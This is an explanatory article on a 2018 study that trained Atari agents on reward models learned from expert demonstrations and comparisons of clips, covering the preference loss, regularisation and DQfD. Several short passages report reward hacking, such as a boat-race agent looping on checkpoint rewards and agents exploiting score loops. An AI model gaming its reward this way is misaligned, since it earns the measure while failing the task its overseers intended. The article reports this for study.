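# Learning a reward model for Atari agents from expert demonstrations and trajectory preferences

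## Demonstrations, preferences and the Atari test

Reward learning trains an artificial agent on a task whose goal nobody has written as a formula. People give feedback on behaviour, a neural network called a reward model learns from that feedback to predict how much reward each observation deserves, and the agent trains on those predictions. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) gave such a system both recordings of an expert playing and judgments about which of two short clips of the agent's play is better. They tested it on nine Atari video games and hid the score from the agent throughout, but used it themselves to check the results.

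### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$, which in Atari is a stack of the last few screen images, and takes an action $a_t$, such as pushing the joystick left. The agent's policy, usually written $\pi$, is the rule for choosing an action given each observation. After each action, the environment returns the next observation and a numerical reward $r_{t+1}$. An episode runs from the start of a game to its end.

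The quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards from the present moment on. Most algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Ibarz and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99 and let the agent act 15 times a second. A point that arrives 100 steps later, or just under seven seconds, therefore counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate point, and one that arrives a minute later counts for about 0.01 per cent as much.

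The Q-value of an action is the return to expect after taking that action and following the policy from then on. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, give the standard definition, which in the notation used here reads

$$Q^{\pi}(o,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G_t \mid o_t = o,\ a_t = a\,\right].$$

(The theory speaks of states, complete descriptions of the situation; in Atari the stacked images stand in for them.) For the best possible policy the Q-values obey a consistency rule, the Bellman equation:

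$$Q^{*}(o,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^{*}(o_{t+1},a')\,\right].$$

An action's Q-value is the immediate reward plus the discounted Q-value of the best next action. An algorithm can therefore start with poor estimates and correct each one using the reward just received and the estimate for the next step. Once the estimates are good, the agent can act well by taking the action with the highest Q-value. An agent that always did this would never discover what the other actions lead to, so it also has to explore. The usual method, $\epsilon$-greedy, is to take a random action a small fraction of the time.

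### Why a reward is hard to write down

All of this assumes that a reward is available. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to construct that function. A simple approximation will often produce behaviour that earns the reward without giving people what they wanted. Tasks such as answering emails or running a business also have no built-in score. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, attribute the difficulty to the user, who has only an implicit understanding of the goal.

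Even in a game, designers can misspecify the reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reported an agent that subverted its environment as a result. According to a later Anthropic post on reward tampering, the game was a boat race with rewards at checkpoints along the course, and the agent collected those rewards instead of completing the race. This is usually called reward hacking, which means behaviour that raises the reward the agent trains on while failing at the intended task.

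### Showing and judging

A demonstration, which is a recording of an expert's observations and actions, can substitute for a written reward. In imitation learning, the agent trains to choose the action the expert chose. This needs an expert who can already do the task, which rules out, for example, controlling a robot with many joints and a very non-human body. Even a perfect imitator can only match the expert. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, trained an agent purely by imitation on 42 Atari games and found it worse than the demonstrator in every one. In most games it could not reproduce all of the expert's choices on the recordings it had trained on. The expert may also play badly. The demonstrator whose recordings Ibarz and colleagues used averaged −8 in Pong, a two-player bat-and-ball game, and never scored above 0, so a perfect imitator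 of that player would lose.

Inverse reinforcement learning uses a demonstration to infer a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour, then trains an agent on that reward with ordinary reinforcement learning. Unlike a policy that copies the expert's actions, the inferred reward captures something of the expert's goal, which an agent can pursue by other means. However, many reward functions fit the same demonstration. A reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstration, because it makes every policy equally good.

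The other substitute is to have people judge the agent's behaviour. Christiano and colleagues showed people two clips of an agent, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better; the annotator could also call them equal or decline to compare them. Judging requires much less skill than demonstrating. The contractors who judged Atari clips played the game for only five minutes beforehand, and they judged only the events they saw in each clip. The annotator's own skill also doesn't limit how well the agent can perform. Leike and colleagues describe the advantage in terms of credit assignment, the problem of working out which past actions led to an outcome. A demonstrator must already have solved that problem, while a judge can leave it to the learning algorithm. They assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They except tasks with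 yes-or-no answers, which are as hard to evaluate as to produce unless they come with an explanation.

Ibarz and colleagues see two weaknesses in learning from comparisons. The first is coverage. The clips come from the agent's own play, so the annotator cannot judge situations the agent never reaches. Montezuma's Revenge, in which a small figure moves through a labyrinth of rooms, is a severe example. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) describes how the player must climb ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and go back to open one of two doors to leave the first room. Random actions very rarely achieve this. In the same paper, an agent without special help for exploration had visited only two of the level's 24 rooms after 50 million frames, even though it had access to the score. An annotator comparing clips from such an agent would repeatedly see the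 same small part of the game, with nothing of note happening, and could do little except call the clips equal. Christiano and colleagues reported that ties never made up a large majority of their data, but Montezuma's Revenge was not among their games.

The second weakness of preferences is low bandwidth. They convey "only a few hundred bits per hour per human". The contractors of Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds over a typical pair of clips, and Ibarz and colleagues use a rate of 750 labels an hour. Each choice carries at most one bit, or about 1.6 bits if ties count as a third answer, and a predictable label carries less. An hour of demonstration records 54,000 actions, each chosen from 18 options, for a theoretical maximum of about 225,000 bits. The true figure is far lower, because an expert's next move usually resembles the last one, and many of those bits reflect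 motor habits that have nothing to do with the goal. The gap is still wide enough to make demonstrations attractive where an expert is available.

### The 2018 study and its games

Demonstrations and comparisons seem to fail in different situations, which suggests using both. Borja Ibarz, Jan Leike, Tobias Pohlen and Shane Legg of DeepMind, with Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, tested this combination in a paper published at NeurIPS 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They took the comparison scheme from Christiano and colleagues, three of whom are also among the six authors, and the learning algorithm from Hester and colleagues. That algorithm, DQfD, trains on both expert play and the agent's own experience. They intended demonstrations to get the agent to parts of a game that random exploration misses, and comparisons to then help it improve on the expert. They also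 studied how well the learned reward fits the real one, whether agents exploit the misfit, and how much wrong labels hurt performance.

Six of the nine games came from earlier work by Christiano and colleagues: Beamrider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert and Seaquest. In Beamrider the player shoots enemy ships, and in Breakout the player uses a paddle to keep a ball in play and break coloured blocks. Enduro is a car race that rewards overtaking. In Q\*bert the player changes the colour of blocks without falling off or meeting an enemy, and in Seaquest the player controls a submarine that shoots fish and other submarines and picks up divers. The earlier work also used Space Invaders, which the 2018 study left out for lack of demonstrations.

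Ibarz and colleagues added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because they are hard to explore. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* classifies Atari games by whether $\epsilon$-greedy exploration is enough to find a high-scoring policy, and for these three it is not. Rewards are sparse in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016) says that a player of Montezuma's Revenge needs a "complex and consistent sequence of actions" to get the first reward. Rewards are denser in Hero and Q\*bert. Q\*bert is one of the original six games, but the same classification also counts it as hard to explore.

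Hester and colleagues had already beaten the best published scores on all three added games by giving demonstrations to an agent that could see the score. The three games are therefore a good test of whether demonstrations still help as much when the agent can't see the score. But they are a poor sample for estimating how much demonstrations help across Atari games in general, which also limits what averages over the nine games can show.

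### Why use games that have a score

The method is meant for tasks without a reward, but testing it on Atari games lets the experimenters see a reward that is hidden from the agent. The games run in the Arcade Learning Environment, a software framework that Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) built around an emulator of the Atari 2600 console. It supplies the screen, accepts 18 joystick actions and typically computes the reward as the change in score between frames. Independent companies designed the games to challenge people, so no researcher could shape the tasks to suit a particular algorithm.

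The 2018 study uses the game's own score as the true reward. The agent cannot see this score, but the researchers can use it for evaluation. They can also use a synthetic annotator, a program that labels a pair of clips by comparing the true reward in each. Most of the experiments used the synthetic annotator instead of people, so the researchers could run many more experiments than human labelling would have allowed.

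The score is "true" in a limited sense, because it measures exactly how well the agent learned to score but only roughly whether it learned what a person watching would want. Machado and colleagues note that in some games an agent can maximise its score by collecting small rewards in a loop while ignoring what a human player would see as the point of the game. The 2016 taxonomy lists Beamrider and Seaquest among the games where simple exploration finds this kind of exploit.

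### Keeping the score from the agent

Atari games show the score on the screen, and a network could learn to read it. Ibarz and colleagues therefore covered the score with a constant black background, as Christiano and colleagues had done in 2017. The 2017 study also blanked the count of enemy ships in Beamrider and the speedometer in Enduro. At one point, a small misalignment between the blanked areas in the demonstrations and in the agent's frames reduced the agent's scores to zero in the games that rely most on demonstrations.

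The end of an episode also reveals the goal, though less obviously. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) notes that an artificial reward of +1 for every step alive and 0 on death is enough for a high score in Breakout. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) explains that a terminal state tells the agent that no more reward can follow. Since almost all Atari games give only positive rewards, this effectively tells the agent to stay alive. Signalling each lost life made the Breakout agent in that paper improve much faster. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) says that results with and without life information are not comparable.

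Both preference studies therefore withheld the life-loss and end-of-episode signals. The game still resets, but the learning algorithm treats play as one continuous episode. This can make learning harder as well as fairer. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026), masking the termination signal cut one agent's normalised score in the simple game Catch from 0.996 to 0.0007, and an artificial signal every 29 steps brought it back to 0.992. The game physically reset in all three conditions. A different agent in that paper barely changed on a miniature Breakout, so the effect depends heavily on the learner and the game. Withholding the life-loss signal can even help. In a randomised version of Montezuma's Revenge, one agent with an exploration bonus averaged 1,127 points without the signal and 142.5 with it.

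With the signals removed, a lost game simply leads into the next one, so the agent has little reason to avoid losing. For the synthetic labels, the researchers therefore replaced each episode end with a penalty, which makes a clip in which the game ends compare worse. The agent has to learn of the penalty through the reward model. Some information about endings still reaches the agent this way, but as feedback that uses up labels. The synthetic annotator's preferences then follow the score plus a penalty.

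Pong is the only game without a penalty. This is probably because Pong already subtracts a point whenever the opponent scores, and because its episodes end after wins as well as losses, so a penalty would also punish winning.

In Seaquest, the submarine has to surface before its air runs out, but the agent never learned to do so. According to Ibarz and colleagues, the penalty when the game ended was too small to outweigh the extra time for shooting enemies.

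## How comparisons of clips train the reward model

A preference label records which of two clips the annotator preferred, but the agent needs a reward for every observation. The reward model therefore predicts a reward for each observation and adds up the predictions over each clip. Training adjusts the network until the clips with higher totals are mostly the ones the annotator preferred. This is the core of Christiano and colleagues' 2017 method, which Ibarz and colleagues kept while changing several other parts.

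### From play to a label

Training runs in 500 iterations of 100,000 agent steps each, and the reward model stays fixed during an iteration. At the end of each iteration, a program draws 25-step clips at random from that iteration's play and pairs them. The synthetic annotator labels the pairs immediately. Human annotators label clips about every six hours, or every 12 iterations, so some of their labels concern behaviour that is already a million steps old.

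The 2017 instructions told contractors to click "tie" if both clips looked about the same and "can't tell" if they didn't understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate. They were to use "can't tell" as little as possible. The experimenters discard the "can't tell" pairs and store every other pair in the annotation buffer as a triple $(\sigma^1, \sigma^2, \mu)$, where $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the clips and $\mu$ is the label. The label is $(1,0)$ if the first clip is better, $(0,1)$ if the second is, and $(0.5,0.5)$ for a tie.

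### The formula and the loss

Let $\hat r(o)$ be the reward that the model predicts for observation $o$, and let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the sums of these predictions over the first and the second clip. The model's probability that the annotator prefers the first clip is

$$\hat P = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and estimates scores from paired comparisons. Chess ratings work similarly: the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Here, the formula depends only on the difference between the two totals. If $\Delta$ is the first total minus the second, it reduces to $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$. The sum has no discount factor, so a reward counts the same whenever it occurs in the clip.

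The training loss is the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the labels, summed over all pairs in the annotation buffer $A$. With $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ for the two numbers in a label, it is

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{A}\Big(\mu_1\log \hat P+\mu_2\log(1-\hat P)\Big).$$

Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 1 over the first clip and 0 over the second. The model then gives the first clip a probability of $e/(e+1) = 0.731$ of being preferred. If the annotator preferred the first clip, this pair adds $-\log 0.731 = 0.31$ to the loss, and if the annotator preferred the second, it adds 1.31. An indifferent label adds 0.81. The lowest possible loss for such a label is $\log 2 = 0.69$, which the model reaches when the two totals are equal, so training on ties pulls the totals together. Christiano and colleagues considered ties quite informative as long as they weren't too common.

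A gradient step then changes the network's weights slightly to lower the loss. The derivative of the loss with respect to $\Delta$ is $\hat P - \mu_1$. In the example, this is $-0.269$ if the annotator preferred the first clip, so the step widens the gap. It is $+0.231$ for an indifferent label and $+0.731$ if the annotator preferred the second clip, so the step narrows the gap in both cases.

Because the formula only adds up the rewards, the loss pushes all 25 predictions in a clip equally in the same direction. One label therefore can't identify which moment made the clip better, and the model has to learn this from many labels. For example, if blocks break more often in preferred clips than in rejected ones, screens with a breaking block end up with a higher reward than screens where the ball is just in flight.

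### Allowing for random answers

People make mistakes even when the choice is obvious. The plain formula doesn't allow for this, because its predicted chance of a wrong answer shrinks towards zero as the difference in reward grows. Both studies therefore assume that the annotator answers at random 10 per cent of the time. Half of those random answers would favour either clip, which gives a corrected probability of

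$$\hat P_e = 0.9\,\hat P + 0.05.$$

In the example, the correction lowers 0.731 to 0.708. It matters much more when a label contradicts a confident prediction. If the model's totals differ by 5 and the annotator prefers the lower clip, the loss is about 5.0 without the correction and 2.9 with it. The correction caps the loss at $-\log 0.05$, or about 3.0, which would otherwise keep growing with the difference. The size of the gradient on each total falls even more sharply, from 0.99 to 0.11, so a single mistaken label can no longer distort the reward much.

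But the correction applies whether the annotator or the model is wrong. If the annotator is right and the model is confidently mistaken, it still cuts that label's effect on the model to about a ninth, so fixing the error takes more labels. If annotators answered at random 10 per cent of the time, about 5 per cent of decided labels would be wrong, which is the lower end of the 5 to 10 per cent that Ibarz and colleagues observed with people.

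### Why the scale is arbitrary

Adding the same constant to every predicted reward raises both clips' total rewards by 25 times that constant. The difference between the totals does not change, so labels on equally long clips cannot determine the offset.

The synthetic annotator's labels do not determine the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward changes the predicted probabilities; for example, a difference of 1 becomes 2, which raises the probability from 0.731 to 0.881. But the annotator always prefers the clip with the higher true reward, however small the margin, so it would give the same labels if every true reward were doubled. When labels are this consistent, the model can always lower its loss by enlarging the differences, and their final size depends on the penalties and the length of training. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*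 (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that noisy comparisons can reveal more than noiseless ones. If an annotator errs exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, the frequency of errors shows how large the differences are. The proof requires unlimited data and exactly this kind of noise, and neither is realistic for a few thousand human labels.

The scale and offset of the reward don't affect which policy is best. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. So does adding a constant $c$ to every reward, which raises every Q-value by $c/(1-\gamma)$, or $100c$ with the discount used here. Adding a constant is harmless only because the agent never sees an episode end; otherwise a positive constant would reward it for staying alive.

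The learning algorithm, however, is very sensitive to the size of rewards, so every 100,000 agent steps Ibarz and colleagues shift and rescale the model's output to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05 over the annotation buffer. For example, if one observation in a hundred has a raw reward of 1 and the rest have 0, normalisation changes these rewards to about 0.50 and −0.005. Ibarz and colleagues found the value 0.05 by experiment. Christiano and colleagues had already used it on Atari because it let them keep the agent settings that worked with the real score. Ibarz and colleagues also tried distributional variants of Q-learning, partly hoping to make the agent less sensitive to scale, but could not get them to train stably.

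### The network and its guards against overfitting

The reward model takes the same input as the agent, four stacked greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels, which together show movement as well as position. The input passes through four convolutional layers, which scan for small local patterns and have 16 filters each. The filters measure 7×7, 5×5, 3×3 and 3×3 pixels and move in steps of 3, 2, 1 and 1. A layer of 64 units follows, and the model then outputs a single number, the predicted reward.

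Even this small network has more than 60,000 weights, and it trains on a few thousand labels at most. Before the main training begins, the model trains on 50,000 batches of 16 pairs, so with 500 labelled pairs, each pair is used 1,600 times on average. After each later iteration, it trains on another 6,250 batches, or 100,000 pairs, one for every step the agent took. A network trained this way could easily memorise the labelled clips and predict badly on everything else.

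Ibarz and colleagues hold out a fraction $1/e$ of the labels, about 37 per cent, to check for overfitting. Under the largest labelling schedule, that is roughly 2,500 of the 6,800 labels. The fraction probably comes from the 2017 method, which trained each model on data randomly resampled with replacement, a procedure that leaves out about $1/e$ of the items. The loss on the held-out labels controls the strength of an L2 penalty on large weights. If the held-out loss is more than 50 per cent above the training loss, the penalty grows by 0.1 per cent per learning step. If it is less than 10 per cent above, the penalty shrinks at the same rate. The penalty can therefore change by a factor of about 2.7 in 1,000 steps, and it adapts to each game and to the growing number of labels.

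A second penalty, proportional to the square of each predicted reward, pushes predictions towards zero and stops consistent labels from driving the totals further and further apart. Ibarz and colleagues also add random noise to the input images, with an amplitude of 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, so that the network cannot rely on exact pixel values. Dropout randomly switches off whole filters during training so that the prediction does not depend on any one of them, and batch normalisation keeps the signals inside the network in a steady range. The assumption that some answers are random also helps, because it reduces the benefit of fitting a wrong label. Ibarz and colleagues did not report the effect of removing these measures one at a time, so it is not clear which of them the method needs.

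### How many labels, and when

The full schedule starts with 500 labels on the agent's initial behaviour and spreads 6,300 more over the 50 million steps of training. After $T$ steps, the labelling rate is roughly proportional to $5{,}000{,}000/(T+5{,}000{,}000)$, so it has halved by step 5 million. The agent's first training iteration gets about 53 labels and the last gets 5, with half of the 6,300 collected in the first 12 million steps. Christiano and colleagues explain the declining rate as a compromise between having a good reward model from the start and adapting it when the agent reaches new situations. The three smaller schedules use one half, one quarter and one sixth as many labels at every stage.

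| Schedule | Total labels | Of these, at the start | Hours of work at 750 labels an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 6,800 | 500 | 9.1 |
| Half | 3,400 | 250 | 4.5 |
| Quarter | 1,700 | 125 | 2.3 |
| Sixth | 1,133 | 83 | 1.5 |

Even with the full schedule of labels, the annotator sees little of what the agent does. For each label, the annotator compares two 25-step clips, so 6,800 labels cover at most 340,000 steps. That is 0.68 per cent of the agent's 50 million steps, hence the claim that it gets feedback on "less than 1%" of its experience. The annotator sees about six hours of play out of more than 900. Even the percentage overstates the feedback, because the annotator gives one answer for 50 steps instead of scoring each step.

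### What changed from the 2017 method

Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on Atari, each on its own random resample of the labels, and averaged their normalised predictions. To choose which pairs of clips to have labelled, they drew ten times as many candidates as they needed and kept those on which the models disagreed most, expecting these labels to be the most informative. Their tests gave mixed results, and the selection made performance worse on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues found that selecting by disagreement did no better than random selection and slowed down the updates, so they used a single model and chose clips at random. This is simpler, but in a game with few rewards, most random pairs will show nothing of interest in either clip.

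The two studies also treat old labels differently. The 2017 system kept only the latest 3,000 so that new labels would carry enough weight after the agent's behaviour changed. The 2018 system kept all of them. By the end of a full run, each iteration added about 5 labels to a buffer of nearly 6,800, so the reward model had many more examples to learn from but adapted more slowly to changes in the agent's behaviour. It partly offset this by training on one pair of clips per agent step, while the 2017 model typically trained on one per ten steps.

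The clip length and the choice of comparisons over scores both come from 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues. In their tests on simulated robots, the model learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening, so the team looked for the shortest clip at which judging time began to grow in proportion to length. They also tried training the model on each clip's true total reward instead of comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, where the size of rewards varies widely. On Atari neither was consistently better, so the main reason to use comparisons there is that people find it easier to compare clips consistently than to score them.

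### Attempts that did not help

Ibarz and colleagues tried several ways to learn more from the same labels. They shared weights between the agent and the reward model, or copied them from the agent to the reward model, because both networks process the same images and have to learn visual features from scratch. Both methods destabilised training. Starting with layers pretrained on CIFAR, a dataset of small photographs, or with fixed random layers slightly reduced the number of labels needed in a few games. Semi-supervised training, which also uses the millions of unlabelled observations, brought little improvement and made training less stable, possibly because it assumes that similar images should get similar predictions, whereas in a game a few pixels can decide whether a point is scored.

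Giving the model the agent's action as an extra input did not help either, so the final version takes only images as input. That may be specific to Atari, where the result of an action soon appears on the screen. In *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, Xue, An and colleagues (2023) used the same loss and the same three kinds of label on simulated robots, but they included the action as an input and went back to an ensemble. The 2018 paper gives no scores for its failed attempts, so they are useful as practical warnings but do not show that the ideas cannot work.

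### How preference learning has changed since

Researchers still use the basic method. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces many of the techniques now applied to language models back to this early work on preferences. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) follows the 2017 procedure in one of its experiments, including the three models, but with 100,000 comparisons. *UBP2* (2026) keeps the Bradley-Terry formula over summed rewards and focuses on learning as much as possible from a limited number of questions. Ibarz and colleagues had found the ensemble disappointing for this purpose.

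Other work changes who gives the labels and how much information each label carries. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) treats feedback from AI models as a major source of reward alongside feedback from people. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a model that processes images and text compares pairs of robot-arm scenes or ranks whole groups of them. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) notes that graded comparisons, which also record how strongly the annotator prefers one clip, have outperformed plain choices.

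Several recent methods address problems with summing predicted rewards over a clip. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that a standard model predicted almost the same reward throughout a clip, although the true reward varied a lot. They attribute this to the loss, which they say stops correcting the model once the preferred clip has the higher predicted total. The gradient actually shrinks gradually, from 0.27 when the totals differ by 1 to 0.007 when they differ by 5, but the loss still does little to make the model identify the decisive moment. Their method gives more weight to steps that resemble an expert demonstration. With 200 labels and one demonstration, it raised success on a simulated sweeping task from 23 to 75 per cent, though some of the gain may come from the demonstration itself, which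 the standard model did not have. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, point to a mismatch between training a model on whole clips and then relying on its predictions for single steps. They update the agent from clip-level estimates instead.

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, train agents without a reward model. They also question whether people judge a clip only by what happens in it. If the agent's average distance to a goal is the same in two clips, a person would prefer the clip in which it is approaching the goal, and a sum of rewards may miss this. The 2017 instructions to judge only visible events were one way to keep people's judgments closer to the formula. Assmus and colleagues instead assume that the annotator also considers how well the agent is likely to do after the clip ends. They collect several answers on each pair, use them to estimate how much better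 one clip is, and update the agent directly from that estimate. SP3O beat three other methods in most tests on simulated robots and a language model, but none of those methods uses a reward model either, so the comparison does not show whether removing it helps.

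## How demonstrations train the agent

The reward model gives the agent a reward for every observation, but the agent still has to find behaviour that earns a high reward. To help the agent do this, Ibarz and colleagues also trained it on recordings of an expert playing. They used DQfD, which Hester and colleagues had designed for agents that receive the game's score, and replaced the score with the reward model's predictions.

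DQfD trains a neural network that outputs a Q-value for each of the 18 actions. Training minimises a sum of four losses:

$$J = J_1 + \lambda_1 J_n + \lambda_2 J_E + \lambda_3 J_{L2}.$$

$J_1$ and $J_n$ make the Q-values obey the Bellman equation over one step and over several steps, respectively. $J_E$ raises the value of the expert's action above the others, and $J_{L2}$ penalises large weights. Hester and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to 1 and $\lambda_3$ to 0.00001. All four losses apply to the demonstrations, but $J_E$ does not apply to the agent's own play because there is no expert action to compare with.

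### The Q-learning losses

The algorithm learns from transitions. Each one consists of an observation, the action taken and the next observation. The one-step loss is the squared difference between the action's Q-value and its target, the right-hand side of the Bellman equation:

$$J_1=\Big(\hat r(o_t)+\gamma\,Q(o_{t+1},a^{*};\theta')-Q(o_t,a_t;\theta)\Big)^2,\qquad a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}Q(o_{t+1},a;\theta).$$

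Here $\theta$ stands for the network's current weights and $\theta'$ for an older copy, the target network. Ibarz and colleagues refresh this copy every 8,000 agent steps, which keeps the target fixed between refreshes while the network learns to match it. The difference inside the brackets is the temporal-difference error, or TD error.

The current network chooses the next action $a^*$, and the target network supplies its value. This split, known as double Q-learning, corrects the upward bias of a plain maximum, which tends to pick whichever action the network has overestimated. Suppose two actions are both worth 1.0, the current network estimates them at 1.3 and 0.9, and the target network estimates them at 0.9 and 1.2. The maximum of the target network's values is 1.2, which is too high. Double Q-learning chooses the first action, which has the current network's higher estimate, and uses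 the target network's value for it, 0.9.

A one-step update carries the effect of a reward back by only one step. The multi-step loss $J_n$ has the same form, but its target adds up the next $n$ rewards before it relies on an estimate:

$$\hat r(o_t)+\gamma\,\hat r(o_{t+1})+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}\hat r(o_{t+n-1})+\gamma^{n}\max_a Q(o_{t+n},a).$$

Training on $n$-step returns spreads the value of a reward more quickly to the moves that led up to it, which matters when there are few recorded demonstrations. Hester and colleagues used $n=10$, or two thirds of a second of play, and Ibarz and colleagues used $n=3$.

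The L2 penalty discourages overfitting, since a large network could easily memorise the small set of demonstrations for each game. These sets range from 10,475 transitions in Breakout to 75,472 in Q\*bert.

### Why Q-learning on demonstrations goes wrong

An expert takes one action in each situation, so the recordings contain no evidence about the other 17 actions. The network still outputs a value for each of them, and these values are arbitrary at first.

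Suppose the expert's next action is worth 1.0, but the network gives 3.0 to an action the expert never tried. If the current step earns no reward, its target should be 0.99, but the maximum selects the untried action and makes it 2.97. The step before that then gets a target of 2.94, and the error continues back through the recording. An agent playing the game would soon try the action, get less than it expected and lower the estimate, but an agent training only on recordings can't make this correction. Double Q-learning doesn't solve this because neither network has data on the untried action. Hester and colleagues conclude that pretraining has no effect without a further loss that constrains these values.

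### The margin loss

That further loss is the large-margin loss. If $a_E$ is the expert's action, it is

$$J_E=\max_{a}\big[Q(o,a)+l(a_E,a)\big]-Q(o,a_E),$$

where $l(a_E,a)$ is 0 for the expert's action and a fixed positive margin for every other action. The loss adds the margin to the value of every action except the expert's, finds the highest result and subtracts the value of the expert's action.

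Take three actions with values of 2.0, 1.6 and 0.5, where the expert chose the second, and a margin of 1:

| Action | Q-value | Margin | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2.0 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Jump (the expert's choice) | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Right | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

The highest sum is 3.0, so the loss is 3.0 − 1.6 = 1.4. A gradient step raises the value of jumping and lowers the value of going left by the same amount, if the network can change each value separately. The loss reaches zero when the value of jumping is at least 1 above the value of every other action, for example when left is 1.3, jump is 2.3 and right is 0.5. The loss then has no effect unless the gap falls below 1 again.

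The margin loss stops the drift by giving the expert's action the highest value. The maximum in the Q-learning target then selects that action, and the recording shows what happened after it. But the margin loss can't replace Q-learning, because it only compares actions within one observation. Adding 100 to all 18 values would leave it unchanged. With the margin loss alone, the agent would copy the expert, but its Q-values would not be consistent from one step to the next, and it could not improve them through its own play.

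Hester and colleagues tested this on Montezuma's Revenge and Q\*bert with an agent that could see the score. Without the margin loss, the agent started with much lower scores and improved more slowly. Removing the multi-step loss hurt its early scores almost as much. Of three other methods that used the same recordings, the two with no loss on the expert's actions did much worse than DQfD, while the third, which used a different imitation loss, came closer.

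Because the formula takes a maximum, it corrects only one non-expert action at a time. If going right had a value of 0.9 in the example, it would also be too close to the expert's action, but the loss wouldn't lower its value until the value of going left had fallen. *Learning from Pixels with Expert Observations* (2023) describes a stricter version that averages over every action that breaks the margin. This version did considerably better than DQfD on many block-building tasks with sparse rewards. It was designed for large action spaces, so the gain might be smaller with Atari's 18 actions.

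A margin of 1 is also large compared with the rewards in the 2018 study. In the earlier example, where one observation in a hundred earns a reward, each reward is about 0.5 after normalisation, so the margin equals two rewards. If one observation in a thousand earns a reward, each is about 1.6. Hester and colleagues used a margin of 0.8 and took the logarithm of the game's points, so 100 points became a reward of 4.6. When two actions are about equally good, the Q-learning losses push their values together while the margin loss pushes them 1 apart. This conflict probably influenced the agent in the 2018 study more than it influenced Hester and colleagues' agent.

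### The replay buffer

The agent stores transitions in a replay buffer and repeatedly draws batches of 32 from it, so it can learn from the same transition more than once. The buffer holds up to a million of the agent's own transitions, and when it is full, new ones overwrite the oldest. It also holds the expert's transitions, which the algorithm never deletes. A separate annotation buffer holds the labelled clips that train the reward model.

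DQfD draws demonstrations more often than their share of the replay buffer, which is only about 1 per cent of transitions in Private Eye and 7 per cent in Q\*bert when the buffer is full. Each transition $i$ has a priority $p_i=|\delta_i|+\epsilon$, where $\delta_i$ is its last TD error, and the chance of drawing it is proportional to $p_i^{\alpha}$. The algorithm therefore concentrates on transitions that it still predicts badly. Demonstrations also get a larger $\epsilon$, which raises their chance of being drawn. Ibarz and colleagues set this bonus to 3 and $\alpha$ to 0.5.

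For example, if an expert transition and an agent transition both have a TD error of 0.1, and the agent's constant is still 0.001, as in the original DQfD, their priorities are 3.1 and 0.101. The algorithm then draws the expert transition about 5.5 times as often, compared with 2.6 times under the original settings. If all errors were this size, demonstrations would make up about 6 per cent of the draws in Private Eye and 29 per cent in Q\*bert. A correction called importance sampling shrinks the updates from transitions that are drawn often, which cancels about half of the expert transitions' advantage.

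Hester and colleagues found that the share of demonstration data their agent used settled at a roughly constant level in most games, but kept growing during training in the hardest ones, including Montezuma's Revenge. They suggest that the demonstrations become more useful as the agent reaches new screens.

### Rewards that change during training

A replay buffer normally stores the reward with each transition. That works if the reward for an event never changes, but here the reward model changes after every iteration of 100,000 steps. A full buffer of a million transitions spans ten iterations, so it would hold rewards from about ten versions of the model, each with its own normalisation. The same event could have a reward of 0.3 in one transition and −0.1 in another, and the Q-values would settle somewhere between them. The problem would be worse for the demonstrations, because they stay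 in the buffer and would keep their earliest rewards for the whole run.

Ibarz and colleagues therefore don't store rewards. The current reward model computes them each time the algorithm draws a batch. The agent updates its network every four steps, so it draws 800,000 transitions per iteration, and the model has to make at least that many predictions. Christiano and colleagues didn't have this problem on Atari in their 2017 study because their agent learned only from recent play.

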